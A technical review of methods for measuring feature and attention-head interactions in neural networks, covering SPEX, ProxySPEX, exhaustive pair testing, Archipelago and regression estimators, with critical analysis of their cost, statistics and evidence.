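The theorem shows that there are few coefficients only by assuming low order, its first condition, and smooth behaviour on masked inputs, so the low order needs separate support. Ren and colleagues argue that an AND of 100 inputs, which disappears if any one of them is masked, would be an overfitted pattern that networks do not commonly learn. They also measured AND interactions in three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and found that the high-order ones were usually close to zero. They acknowledge that high-order interactions appear in special cases, but argue that these can be summarised as one simple effect.

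The other two conditions are plausible for many classifiers, and Ren and colleagues consider them more important than the network's architecture, but they do not always hold. In the invented example with "never" and "fails", the average output is 0 with no words, −2 with one and 3 with both, which violates the second condition. The brain-scan model that switched to "healthy" when irrelevant patches turned black violates the third.

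Ren and colleagues also tested sparsity on image, point-cloud and tabular models. They sorted the AND interactions by size, found that most were near zero, and counted those larger than 5% of the largest one as significant. But the interactions below this threshold can still have a large total effect. A hundred interactions at 1% of the maximum, all with the same sign, add as much to the output as the largest interaction. These results therefore don't support algorithms that require the remaining interactions to be exactly zero.

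For the parity basis, Butler and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hahn and Rofin, *Why are sensitive functions hard for transformers?*, as showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are low-order. The connection between sensitivity and order is simple to derive. The influence of part i measures how strongly the output responds when a mask adds or removes that part, and it equals the sum of F(T)² over all sets T that contain i. Adding up the influences of all parts counts each squared coefficient once for every member of its set:

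total influence = Σ over all T of |T| · F(T)²

If the variance is 1 and the total influence is 2, sets of ten or more parts can hold at most 20% of the variance. A network that is biased towards low sensitivity is therefore also biased towards low order. But low sensitivity doesn't imply few coefficients. A function that adds up 1,500 equally important words has 1,500 coefficients and a total influence of 1, the lowest possible for this variance. The HotpotQA results also show that a general tendency of transformers doesn't set a limit for a particular model, text and method of masking.

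Butler and colleagues also give a theoretical motivation for hierarchy, citing research by Abbe and colleagues on a "staircase" property, in which networks use lower-order terms to learn higher-order ones. Because this property describes how networks learn, it makes hierarchy in the trained network plausible but does not guarantee it.

### Checking sparsity on a new model

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the underlying structure is not sparse. If a function has too many coefficients, most of SPEX's bins never yield a set that passes its tests, so it returns a short list that looks like the explanation of a simple model. ProxySPEX still returns its usual number of terms, because it cuts the list of terms from its trees to a fixed length.

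The first check on a surrogate is its R² on masks not used to fit it. With 1,000 new masks and a true R² of about 0.7, the estimate is typically off by less than 0.02. A linear fit, which uses only single parts, gives a baseline on the same masks, and a surrogate that barely improves on it provides little evidence for its interactions. Repeating the test with masks that keep 90% of the parts also helps. Such a mask keeps all the members of an AND of five 59% of the time, compared with 3% for a mask that keeps half the parts, so an AND missing from the surrogate has a much larger effect on the error.

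The second check is to increase the number of bins. If more bins produce new terms and a higher R², the earlier list was short because the decoder missed terms. If the terms and R² stay the same, the remainder probably consists of a huge number of tiny coefficients or sets too large to decode. For a text of 1,500 words, raising b from 8 to 12 would separate most of the 2,900 coefficients in the earlier example but would make no difference with a million. It would also take 688,128 evaluations instead of 43,008.

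A user can check whether b is large enough without running new evaluations. The masks for b = 8 contain a complete design for b = 6, consisting of the masks that use only the first six groups in each matrix. The user can decode this smaller design first and then the full one. If the number of terms and R² are still rising from b = 6 to b = 8, more bins would probably help. Kang and colleagues compared R² for b = 4, 6 and 8 but reported the number of recovered terms only for b = 8.

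A third check is to repeat the whole procedure with new random groups. A large coefficient should appear again, but a set that SPEX decoded by mistake from a mixed bin should not, because the new groups mix different coefficients. The overlap between runs also gives a rough estimate of how many coefficients are missing. If two runs find 80 terms each and share 60, the capture-recapture formula used to count wildlife gives 80 · 80/60, or about 107 terms that SPEX could find. The true number is probably higher, because large coefficients are easier to find in both runs. For ProxySPEX, one can fit the trees separately to two halves of the masks and compare the lists of terms.

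Agreement between runs does not rule out errors that every run shares. If the interactions come from the model's reaction to placeholders, they will appear in every run, along with the high R². The user can detect this only by changing how parts are removed.

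## Finding interacting attention heads

The masks discussed so far mostly remove pieces of the input, but Butler and colleagues also used them on attention heads. At each position in a text, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions, and adds the result to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of them can use the others' output.

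Masking a head means overwriting its output while leaving the prompt intact. Because f(S) is usually a score over many prompts, the interactions describe how the model does a task rather than how it reached one answer.

### What replaces a removed head

There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts.
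- Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different prompt.

Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer on one prompt, and 4 on average over the reference prompts. Ignoring changes in later layers, zero ablation lowers the score by 5 and mean ablation lowers it by 1. Resampling also lowers it by 1 on average, but the amount depends on which reference prompt is drawn. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts, which isolates what the head does for a specific task. Zero ablation also removes constant contributions, such as general grammar processing.

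*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special meaning in the network. Zeroing an irrelevant head can also give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) offers this as the reason its reduced models had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation. A fourth option, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), is to replace the output with a constant optimised for the task.

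The choice of replacement value also affects the size of interactions. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons and similarly small units in four language models that judged statements true or false. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is the midpoint, 1, which changes the activation by 2 on each statement. Replacing the activation with 0 instead changes it by 3 on the true statement and by 1 on the false one. Within the natural range of activations, the contributions of later units changed roughly linearly with the neuron's activation. If the neutral value gives an interaction of 1 between the neuron and a later unit, zero ablation would therefore give about 1.5 on the true statement and 0.5 on the false one.

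### Why heads interact

One head may depend on another. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), removing an early head also disrupts the later heads that build on it. If the answer needs both heads, removing either one does all the damage. Alternatively, one head may take over when another is gone, in which case removing either one does no damage but removing both does. In a simplified case where the score is 1 or 0:

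| | Both heads needed | One backs up the other |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only one | 0 | 1 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |
| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of damage from separate removals | 2 | 0 |

The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads called name movers help output this name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 in raw scores, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

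*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers and reported that ranking components by the damage from removing them does not fully reflect how the intact network works. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, known as self-repair, by subtraction. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

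The backup effect also depends on earlier heads influencing later ones. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name and another group, the negative heads, attend more to it. The negative heads lower the score of whatever they attend to. Without the name movers, the backup heads copy the name more strongly and the negative heads suppress it less.

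Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads are gone. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating units already oppose the main signal in the intact model, so removing the signal only releases them. Of 81 later units they tested, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, 52 of them by counteracting it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven counteracted the signal. The backups also seem not to be completely dormant in Gong and colleagues' figures, since they directly contribute 0.57 to the lead of "Mary" before the removal and 1.68 after it. The four-model study covers only true-or-false judgements read from a single token, so the explanation may not hold for other tasks. Masks would reveal an interaction in either case but would not show which explanation is right.

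Normalisation may also cause interactions. The network rescales the residual stream before each layer, so removing one head changes the relative weight of all the others. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation explains only a small part of that increase.

Several studies have measured pairs of heads directly, but they use "redundancy" inconsistently. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six important heads in a transformer for particle physics. For one pair, removing both heads lowered the score by 0.73, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to 2.24. The paper calls this redundancy because the joint drop is smaller than the sum. But the separate drops average 1.12, more than the drop from removing both,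 so the heads are not backups for each other. The interaction is +1.51, the same sign as for two heads that are both needed.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten GPT-2 heads on the "Mary" task, using mean ablation. Three heads had almost no effect when removed alone but contributed substantially in pairs. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and reports three heads that can substitute for one another, two of them in the same layer. These studies chose their heads in advance, which kept the number of pairs small.

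### The ProxySPEX experiment

Butler and colleagues instead searched for interactions among all 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted the surrogate to accuracy on the 120 US-history questions and held out another 111 for testing. All 231 questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They repeated the experiment on layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32.

For each group, they evaluated 5,000 random subsets, setting the other heads to zero and scaling up the remaining output. Each evaluation took 1.7 seconds, so each group took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100. The 5,000 subsets correspond to α ≈ 7.9 in ProxySPEX's usual rule, near the top of the range used in the text experiments.

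They then pruned the model to three different numbers of retained heads, using three methods:

- ProxySPEX, with the integer program choosing the heads that maximise the surrogate's predicted accuracy
- a LASSO fit to the same 5,000 subsets, which scores only single heads
- best-of-5,000, which tries 5,000 random subsets of the target size and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions

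ProxySPEX had the highest accuracy on the test questions for every layer group and every number of heads. Butler and colleagues (2026) add that pruning can make the model more accurate than the complete model. This is plausible, because earlier studies also found heads whose removal improves performance.

They also divided the sum of the surrogate's squared parity coefficients among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Single heads accounted for most of the total in the early layers. Interactions accounted for more in the deeper layers, and most of their share came from interactions between heads in the same layer. A three-layer group has fewer pairs of heads within layers (1,488) than across them (3,072), so the number of possible pairs does not explain the larger within-layer share.

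### How far to trust the pruning result

With 111 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. Comparing two pruned models on the same questions removes only some of this uncertainty. Suppose there are 20 questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, 13 by the first model and 7 by the second. The first model's accuracy is then 5.4 points higher, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 26% of the time if the models were equally good. ProxySPEX's wins in all nine settings are stronger evidence than any single win, but they are not independent, because every setting uses the same questions and each surrogate is used in three of them.

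Best-of-5,000 is a weak baseline because it samples only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, and the subset it picks scores well on the 120 questions partly by luck. The LASSO is a better comparison because it uses the same data, but leaving out interactions is not its only difference from ProxySPEX. With 96 heads there are only 4,560 pairs, so Butler and colleagues could have included them all as terms in the LASSO. That would have shown whether the improvement came from pairs, from larger interactions or from the boosted trees.

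The random subsets usually keep between 38 and 58 of the 96 heads, so the surrogate has to extrapolate when the target number of heads is much larger or smaller. The rest of the network remains intact, so a typical mask removes only about 48 of the model's 1,024 heads, but this can still do severe damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that removing either of two heads in this model's second layer alone lowers average accuracy on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, by 26 to 38 points. A random mask in the early group removes at least one of these heads three times out of four, so much of the data for that group probably comes from a badly impaired model.

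This also complicates the finding that early heads work mostly independently. If accuracy depended entirely on keeping both of those heads, single-head terms would still account for two thirds of its variance over random masks. Heads can therefore depend strongly on each other even when the surrogate is mostly linear.

The rescaling step creates a different problem because it makes each head's effective contribution depend on which others in its layer remain. If a mask keeps k of a layer's 32 heads, Butler and colleagues multiply the remaining output by 32/k, which has the same effect on the residual stream as replacing each removed head's contribution with the average contribution of the kept heads. With 16 heads kept, the factor is 2. Keeping one more lowers it to 1.88, which shrinks the contributions of the first 16 by 6%. Rescaling could therefore produce some of the interactions within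 layers. It would not by itself explain why they grow with depth, since the same rule applies in every layer. Repeating the experiment without rescaling would show how much it matters.

Accuracy can also create interactions between heads because it usually doesn't fall much below chance. Suppose the full model scores 65% on four-choice questions, and removing either of two heads lowers this to 40%. If the effects were additive, removing both would give 15%, but a model that guesses still scores about 25%. The measured interaction is then about 10 points, even if removing each head weakens the model's reasoning independently of the other.

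Even a reliable gain from pruning shows only that the surrogate helps to choose heads. Finding out what the heads compute or why they interact would take follow-up experiments on particular heads. Butler and colleagues describe a follow-up for words in the 2026 article, using the altered trolley problem. Replacing only "trolley" with a synonym had little effect on GPT-4o mini, but replacing all four words in the interaction that SPEX found brought the failure rate close to zero. They report no such follow-up for attention heads, and they tested pruned versions of only one model, using only US-history questions.

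### Searching every head with fewer masks

Bair and colleagues search the entire network at once but do not measure interactions. They look for heads that matter for a particular skill, such as mathematics or writing code, and assume that few heads matter and that the effect of masking several heads is approximately the sum of their individual effects. Under these assumptions, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, suggests that the number of masks can grow as slowly as the number of pools in group testing.

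Each mask removes 1% to 5% of the heads, because removing more can damage the whole model and hide the effects of individual heads. The experiment on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K used 100 masks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each removing about 20 heads. Each head is removed by about two masks, and a LASSO regression estimates its effect from the results.

Removing the five highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 41 points over three runs, and on the general benchmarks by one point. Two of the heads this search found also appeared in an earlier study of arithmetic, which supports the method. That study found that one head attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The two heads probably interact, since a sum needs both numbers, but single-head scores cannot show this. When masks remove 2% of heads at random, only one mask in 2,500 removes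 both heads of a given pair.

Bair and colleagues also provide indirect evidence of interactions. One of their comparison methods removes each of the 1,024 heads in turn and takes the five with the largest effects. Another removes the most important head, tests all the others again, and repeats until it has five. If the effects were additive, both methods would choose the same heads. Removing the heads chosen by the repeated search did more damage on all four skills, for example 55 points instead of 48 on GSM8K and 59 instead of 43 on rhyming. Some of the difference could be noise, because the searches used small samples of questions.

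Removing the heads found by the 100-mask search lowered the GSM8K score by 48 points in that comparison, as much as removing those found by testing every head once. Bair and colleagues claim the search needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than the repeated search, but this count leaves out the search for good settings. They recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at three removal rates, which takes 1,800 evaluations if every combination uses new masks, more than the 1,024 needed to test each head once. The ranking is also unstable. With 100 masks, the five highest-ranked heads included on average only a third of the five found by testing every head.

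Bair and colleagues compared their method directly with ProxySPEX by removing the top five heads each one found. This lowered the GSM8K score by 41.1 points for their method, which used 300 masks, and by 41.9 points for ProxySPEX, which used 500. Neither method had a clear advantage overall. ProxySPEX had an easier task because it searched only three layers, which contained both of the known arithmetic heads. But it had a tenth of the masks that Butler and colleagues used, and the test measures how well a method finds important single heads, which does not require knowing how they interact.

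### Circuit discovery from inside the network

Circuit discovery is the search for the components, and often the connections between them, that produce a behaviour. ACDC removes connections one at a time and discards those with little effect. Gradient methods are much faster. Attribution patching runs the model on a normal and an altered prompt, then calculates how sensitive the score is to each head's output. It multiplies this sensitivity by the change in the head's output between the two prompts to estimate the effect of replacing one output with the other. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this for every head.

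Contextual decomposition, which Hsu and colleagues applied to transformer circuits in 2024, needs no gradients. It splits each activation into two parts, one from chosen components and one from everything else, and carries both forward through the network.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | control of head outputs; any score | 5,000 evaluations for 96 heads | single heads and interactions |
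| Compressed sensing | control of head outputs; any score | 100 to 300 evaluations for 1,024 heads, plus tuning | single heads |
| Attribution patching | activations, gradients and a differentiable score | two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | approximate effects of single heads |
| Contextual decomposition | weights, activations and a splitting rule for each type of layer | forward calculations | contributions of components to one another and to the output |
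| Conditional co-ablation | control of head outputs; output probabilities; a known set of main heads | 284 evaluations for 141 heads | heads that become important when the main heads are gone |

When SPEX masks input words, it can work with a model that outsiders can only query, such as GPT-4o mini. This advantage largely disappears with attention heads, because someone who can switch off a head usually has the weights and can calculate gradients too. Masking still has advantages over gradients, because it can use accuracy, which has no useful gradient, and it measures the effects of large changes directly.

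Backup heads are hard to find with single removals or gradients, because they may have little effect while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, compares the effect of removing each candidate head before and after removing the main heads. The change in effect equals the sum of all interactions, of any order, between the candidate and the main heads, if the interactions are calculated over sets of removed heads.

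On the "Mary" task, this method ranked a true backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Single removals did so 60% of the time and gradient methods on the intact model at most 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A gradient method that also compared the model before and after the main heads were removed reached 94% too. Testing the network with the main heads missing therefore matters most for finding backups. Random masks do this without anyone having to identify the main heads first, but they also remove many unrelated heads at the same time.

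The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied task. The method's ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

### Groups of neurons

Models have far more neurons than attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers, so ProxySPEX's rule would require about 17 million evaluations even at α = 2. Researchers therefore choose which groups to remove in other ways.

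*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masks larger and larger sets of neurons until the model's language ability collapses. This avoids testing every combination, but a smaller untested set might also cause the collapse, and the procedure does not show which of the masked neurons interact.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use gradients to find neurons that are important on the same prompts, link them in a graph and look for tightly connected groups. They then test each group in two ways, by removing it and by removing all the other neurons in the relevant layers. With groups of at most 128 neurons, they could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. These ablations confirm that a group matters as a whole, but the search selects neurons that are important together,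 and such neurons need not interact.

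## Comparison with testing every pair

The 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct form only 4,560 pairs, fewer than the 5,000 random subsets that Butler and colleagues evaluated. At that size, one can simply test every pair. Exhaustive pairwise probing starts with everything in place, removes each part alone and each two parts together, and calculates for every pair

D(i, j) = f(all) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without both)

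D is 0 if the damage from removing both parts equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The procedure doesn't use codes or trees, and it doesn't assume sparsity.

### What a pair test measures

Each of the four outputs is a sum of AND coefficients. A set that contains i but not j contributes to f(all) and to f(without j), which have opposite signs, so it cancels. A set with neither part contributes to all four outputs and cancels too. Only the sets that contain both parts are left, and they contribute only to f(all):

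D(i, j) = Σ of a(T), over all T that contain i and j

In the simplified review "Her acting never fails to impress", the invented coefficients were −2 for "never", −2 for "fails", 7 for the two together and −1 for those two with "impress". For "never" and "fails", D is 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 6, which is 7 − 1. For "never" and "impress", D is −1, although the only coefficient that involves both words is the one for all three.

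Methods that use random masks estimate something else. The Banzhaf interaction, 4·F({i, j}) for a pair, is the same difference of four outputs, averaged over all the ways of keeping or removing the other parts. In AND coefficients, it is

4·F({i, j}) = Σ of a(T)/2^(|T|−2), over all T that contain i and j

so larger sets count for less. For "never" and "fails" this gives 7 − 1/2 = 6.5. With all the other words removed, the difference would be 7, the AND coefficient itself.

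The gap widens quickly with the size of the set. In the earlier example of ten words that add 3 to the output only when all ten are present, D is 3 for each of their 45 pairs, while the Banzhaf interaction is 3/256, or about 0.012. Both numbers are correct, but someone who wants to know why the model gave this answer to this text will usually care more about D. Pair tests also avoid the strange inputs that random masks produce, with about half the words missing.

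The single removals show whether the 45 results come from one set of ten words or from 45 separate pairs, which the D values alone don't show. Removing one word lowers the output by 3 if there is one set of ten, and by 27 if each word belongs to nine pairs that each add 3.

### Counting evaluations

For n parts, testing every pair takes

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

evaluations. The same reasoning extends to larger sets. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the general form, an alternating sum over all 2^k ways of including or excluding k parts. For a triple, that is eight outputs, but the pair tests have already supplied seven of them, so each triple costs one more evaluation.

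| Parts | All pairs | All pairs and triples | SPEX, b = 8 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,276 | 20,876 | 27,648 | 2,258 |
| 96 | 4,657 | 147,537 | 31,488 | 5,057 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | 31,488 | 5,315 |
| 300 | 45,151 | 4.5 million | 35,328 | 19,749 |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 167 million | 43,008 | 79,726 |
| 1,024 | 524,801 | 179 million | 43,008 | 81,920 |

With its usual 256 bins per matrix, SPEX takes six times as many evaluations as testing every pair on an input of 100 parts. It takes fewer evaluations only above 265 parts. Using fewer bins lowers this threshold to 125 parts for b = 6 and 59 for b = 4, but the decoder then finds fewer coefficients. ProxySPEX starts to take fewer evaluations than pair testing at about 107 parts with α = 8 and at about 15 with α = 2.

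Random masks therefore saved no evaluations over testing every pair of the 96 heads. Any advantage must come from what they measure and from interactions among more than two heads. Testing all 142,880 triples as well would take nearly three more days at 1.7 seconds per evaluation, whereas 5,000 random masks take about two and a half hours and give information about sets of every size. SPEX needs fewer evaluations than testing all pairs and triples when there are 55 or more parts.

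Pair tests also become impractical for the whole network. Testing every pair among all 1,024 heads of the same model would take about ten days on one processor, compared with 20 hours for SPEX's design. However, the masks for pair tests are all known in advance, so they can be run in parallel, as SPEX's can.

### Three heads that back each other up

Suppose three heads can each do the same job, so the output is 1 if the mask keeps at least one of them and 0 if it removes all three. The rest of the network doesn't affect the output.

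Removing any one head leaves the output at 1. Removing any two also leaves it at 1, because the third takes over. Every pair test therefore gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and a researcher who ran all 4,657 evaluations would conclude that none of the 96 heads matters.

In the AND basis, the coefficients are 1 for each head, −1 for each pair and 1 for the three together. For any pair, D adds the pair's −1 to the triple's 1, and the two cancel. The parity coefficients don't cancel. Written in parities, the output is

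f(S) = 7/8 − (1/8) · Σ of (−1)^|S∩T|, over the seven non-empty sets T of the three heads

so all seven coefficients other than the constant have size 1/8: three for single heads, three for pairs and one for the triple. One random mask in eight removes all three heads, which makes about 625 of 5,000. The average effect of keeping a head is 1/4, and the Banzhaf interaction of each pair is −1/2, the negative sign that one expects of parts that replace each other.

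Ordinary text can have the same structure. If three sentences in a passage each state the answer to a question, deleting any two may change nothing.

A triple test finds the three heads, since 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1. If four heads are interchangeable, the triple tests also give zero, and the next step would be to test all 3.3 million sets of four. Random masks also give a weak signal when eight heads are interchangeable, because all the coefficients shrink to 1/256 and only about 20 masks in 5,000 remove all eight.

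Pair tests on the complete input are thus best at finding parts that are all needed, and blind to backups with more than two members. If all the other parts are removed instead of kept, the reverse is true:

| Value of the pair difference | Others all kept | Others all removed | Average over random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts that are all needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Three parts that back each other up | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

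### Testing each pair in two contexts

In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) proposed Archipelago, a method that uses both of these extremes. Its detector calculates the pair difference once with all the other features kept and once with all of them removed, then averages the squares of the two results. Squaring prevents a positive and a negative result from cancelling. Each pair of the three backup heads scores (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, so Archipelago would find them. It needs twice as many evaluations as ordinary pair tests, or 9,314 for 96 parts.

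Tsang and colleagues describe averaging over random contexts as the thorough way to identify a pair, and present their two contexts as a substitute that takes less computation. To justify the substitute, they assume that no interaction of more than three features requires some of them to be present and others to be absent. This is reasonable for words, since a placeholder has no meaning that could combine with the remaining words. It is less safe for attention heads, some of which change their behaviour when others are missing. The context with everything else removed is also of little use if the network can't function in that state, and a language model with only two of its 1,024 heads left would probably fail whichever two they were.

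In a test on artificial functions of 40 features, the detector ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. The Shapley interaction index, which also averages over other contexts, did no better than guessing on two of the functions, which used overlapping ANDs of 20 features each. Tsang and colleagues chose the functions to suit the two contexts their detector uses, so the result mainly illustrates how badly averaging over many contexts weakens the signal from a large AND.

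A second experiment, on BERT and the image classifier ResNet152, is more informative about trained networks. It compared the highest-ranked pairs before and after adding another context to the average. Adding the all-removed context to the all-kept one changed the list a great deal, much more than adding one random context to another did. This means that which pairs appear to interact in these two networks depends heavily on what else is present. The list soon became stable as the experiment added more random contexts, which Tsang and colleagues take as support for stopping at two. Part of that stability is automatic, because each new context has a smaller weight in the average than the one before.

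Archipelago finds larger sets by merging overlapping pairs. If {1, 2} and {2, 3} both score highly, it reports {1, 2, 3}. This requires no tests beyond the pair tests, but the result is the same whether there is a true three-way interaction or only the two pairwise ones.

Tsang and colleagues also object to showing readers a pair difference as the score. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score by 2 and together lower it by 3. The difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, so the pair gets a positive score although both words are negative. Archipelago instead scores a set as f(only the set kept) − f(none), which is −3 here. On BERT, the highest and lowest tenth of these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley–Taylor index, another extension of the Shapley value to sets. The high correlation is unsurprising, because Archipelago's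 score is essentially the model's rating of the phrase by itself. It measures the words' combined effect but not whether they interact, so a reader also needs the pair difference. Archipelago is still used as a comparison, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting sets of features in image classifiers.

### Exact answers and noisy outputs

If the model always gives the same output for the same mask, a pair test gives the exact value of D, however small.

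Estimates from random masks are never this precise, even for a deterministic model, because the effects of all the other parts act as noise. If the output has a standard deviation of 1 over random masks, the standard error of a Banzhaf interaction estimated from m masks is about 4/√m, or 0.057 for 5,000 masks. Among 4,560 pairs, the largest error would typically be near 0.2, so interactions weaker than that are hard to distinguish from chance. A regression that explains most of the variation in the output reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

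The comparison changes when the outputs themselves are noisy, for instance because a model samples its answers at random. A pair test combines four outputs, so if each has an independent error of σ, the result has an error of 2σ. Random masks average the noise over every evaluation. Suppose no larger set matters, so that both methods estimate the same number, and both use 4,657 evaluations. The errors, in units of the output's standard deviation over random masks, are then:

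| Noise in each evaluation | Error of a pair test | Error with random masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.066 |

The pair test does better only while the noise stays below about 3% of the output's normal variation. Repeating each evaluation a hundred times reduces the error only to a tenth. Testing many pairs adds to the problem, because the largest of 4,560 results would reach about 7σ by chance alone.

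Accuracy on a fixed list of questions is an intermediate case. For the 96 heads, f(S) is repeatable, so D is exact for those 120 questions. But one question that changes from right to wrong shifts D by 0.8 percentage points, and a different set of 120 questions would give different results. Only using more questions reduces this error. Random masks don't remove it either, because every mask uses the same questions.

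### Regression on every pair

Another way to include every pair is to evaluate the model on random masks and fit a regression with a term for each part and each pair. This doesn't require a separate mask for each pair, so it shifts computation from running the model to fitting the regression.

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with two regressions of this kind, giving all of them the same number of masks. Faith-Banzhaf counts all masks equally, while Faith-Shap gives the most weight to masks that keep very few parts or nearly all of them. The average R² on random test masks was:

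| Text | Parts | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Faith-Banzhaf, triples | Faith-Shap, pairs | Faith-Shap, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | | 0.82 | |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | | 0.17 | |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 | −2.28 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | | 0.32 | |

Kang and colleagues write in a figure caption that SPEX uniformly outperforms all the alternatives on the film reviews, but in their table, regression with triples is slightly ahead on reviews of 16 to 31 words. On HotpotQA, plain regression does best in both groups. With about 20 to 25 texts per group, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance. These results suggest that SPEX is about as good as listing every pair on inputs of up to 63 parts, and no better than listing every triple where that is possible.

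This is to be expected, because the regressions had ample data. These inputs had at least 21,504 masks, while even the regression with triples had at most 4,992 terms for 31 parts. The regression also estimates every term, including small ones that SPEX's decoder would miss. But Kang and colleagues found that with a sixteenth of the masks, regressions with triples or sets of four often lacked enough data for a good fit, and SPEX often did better than regressions with pairs.

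Faith-Shap, like SHAP, scores low because it isn't designed to predict half-masked texts. The Shapley–Taylor index did even worse, with an R² of −711 for triples on reviews of 16 to 31 words. This may be because its scores below the highest order are plain AND coefficients, which describe nearly empty texts. It didn't finish within half an hour on the two question-answering collections.

The number of terms limits regression. For 100 parts and 31,488 masks, a table with a column for every part and pair takes about 1.3 gigabytes when stored as 8-byte numbers. Adding the triples raises this to 42 gigabytes, and the pairs of 1,000 parts with 43,008 masks would need 172 gigabytes. Ordinary least squares also needs at least as many masks as terms. LASSO can work with fewer masks if most coefficients are close to zero, but it still has to search all the columns.

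Butler and colleagues left regressions on all pairs out of the ProxySPEX experiments, saying that enumerating all interactions was infeasible for inputs that long. That reason is fair for reviews of 512 words, which have 131,329 terms up to order two, but much weaker for their captioned photographs, where 85 parts give only 3,656 terms. As with the attention heads, the comparison with a LASSO on single parts does not show how well a regression on pairs would have done.

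### Estimators for larger inputs

In their own experiments, Kang and colleagues fitted pairs for up to 63 parts and triples for up to 31, although they give a limit of about 20 features for existing interaction scores. That limit better describes exact calculation, since checking an estimate against the true answer normally requires evaluating every mask. Thies and colleagues, for example, evaluated all masks only for inputs of up to 25 parts.

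The shapiq package contains most of the estimators in this family. SHAP-IQ (2023) estimates each interaction as a weighted average of the outputs, using the same sampled masks for every interaction. It is fast, but its errors grow with the size of the outputs and the order of the interaction. KernelSHAP-IQ (2024) fits a regression instead. It is more accurate but needs many more masks because it has so many terms to fit.

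The newer methods can handle larger inputs because they don't treat every interaction as a candidate. Without its bias correction, ProxySHAP reports only sets whose members appear together on a path through one of its boosted trees. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, with at most ten triples on the path to each, so a thousand trees yield at most 320,000 triples regardless of input size, while an input of 1,000 features has 166 million possible triples. The correction removes this advantage because it generally gives every set a nonzero estimate. Without the correction, ProxySHAP ran on inputs of more than 1,000 features and estimated pair interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX in less time. This result is only weak evidence about language models, because exact answers for comparison are available at that size only for models with a special structure, such as tree ensembles.

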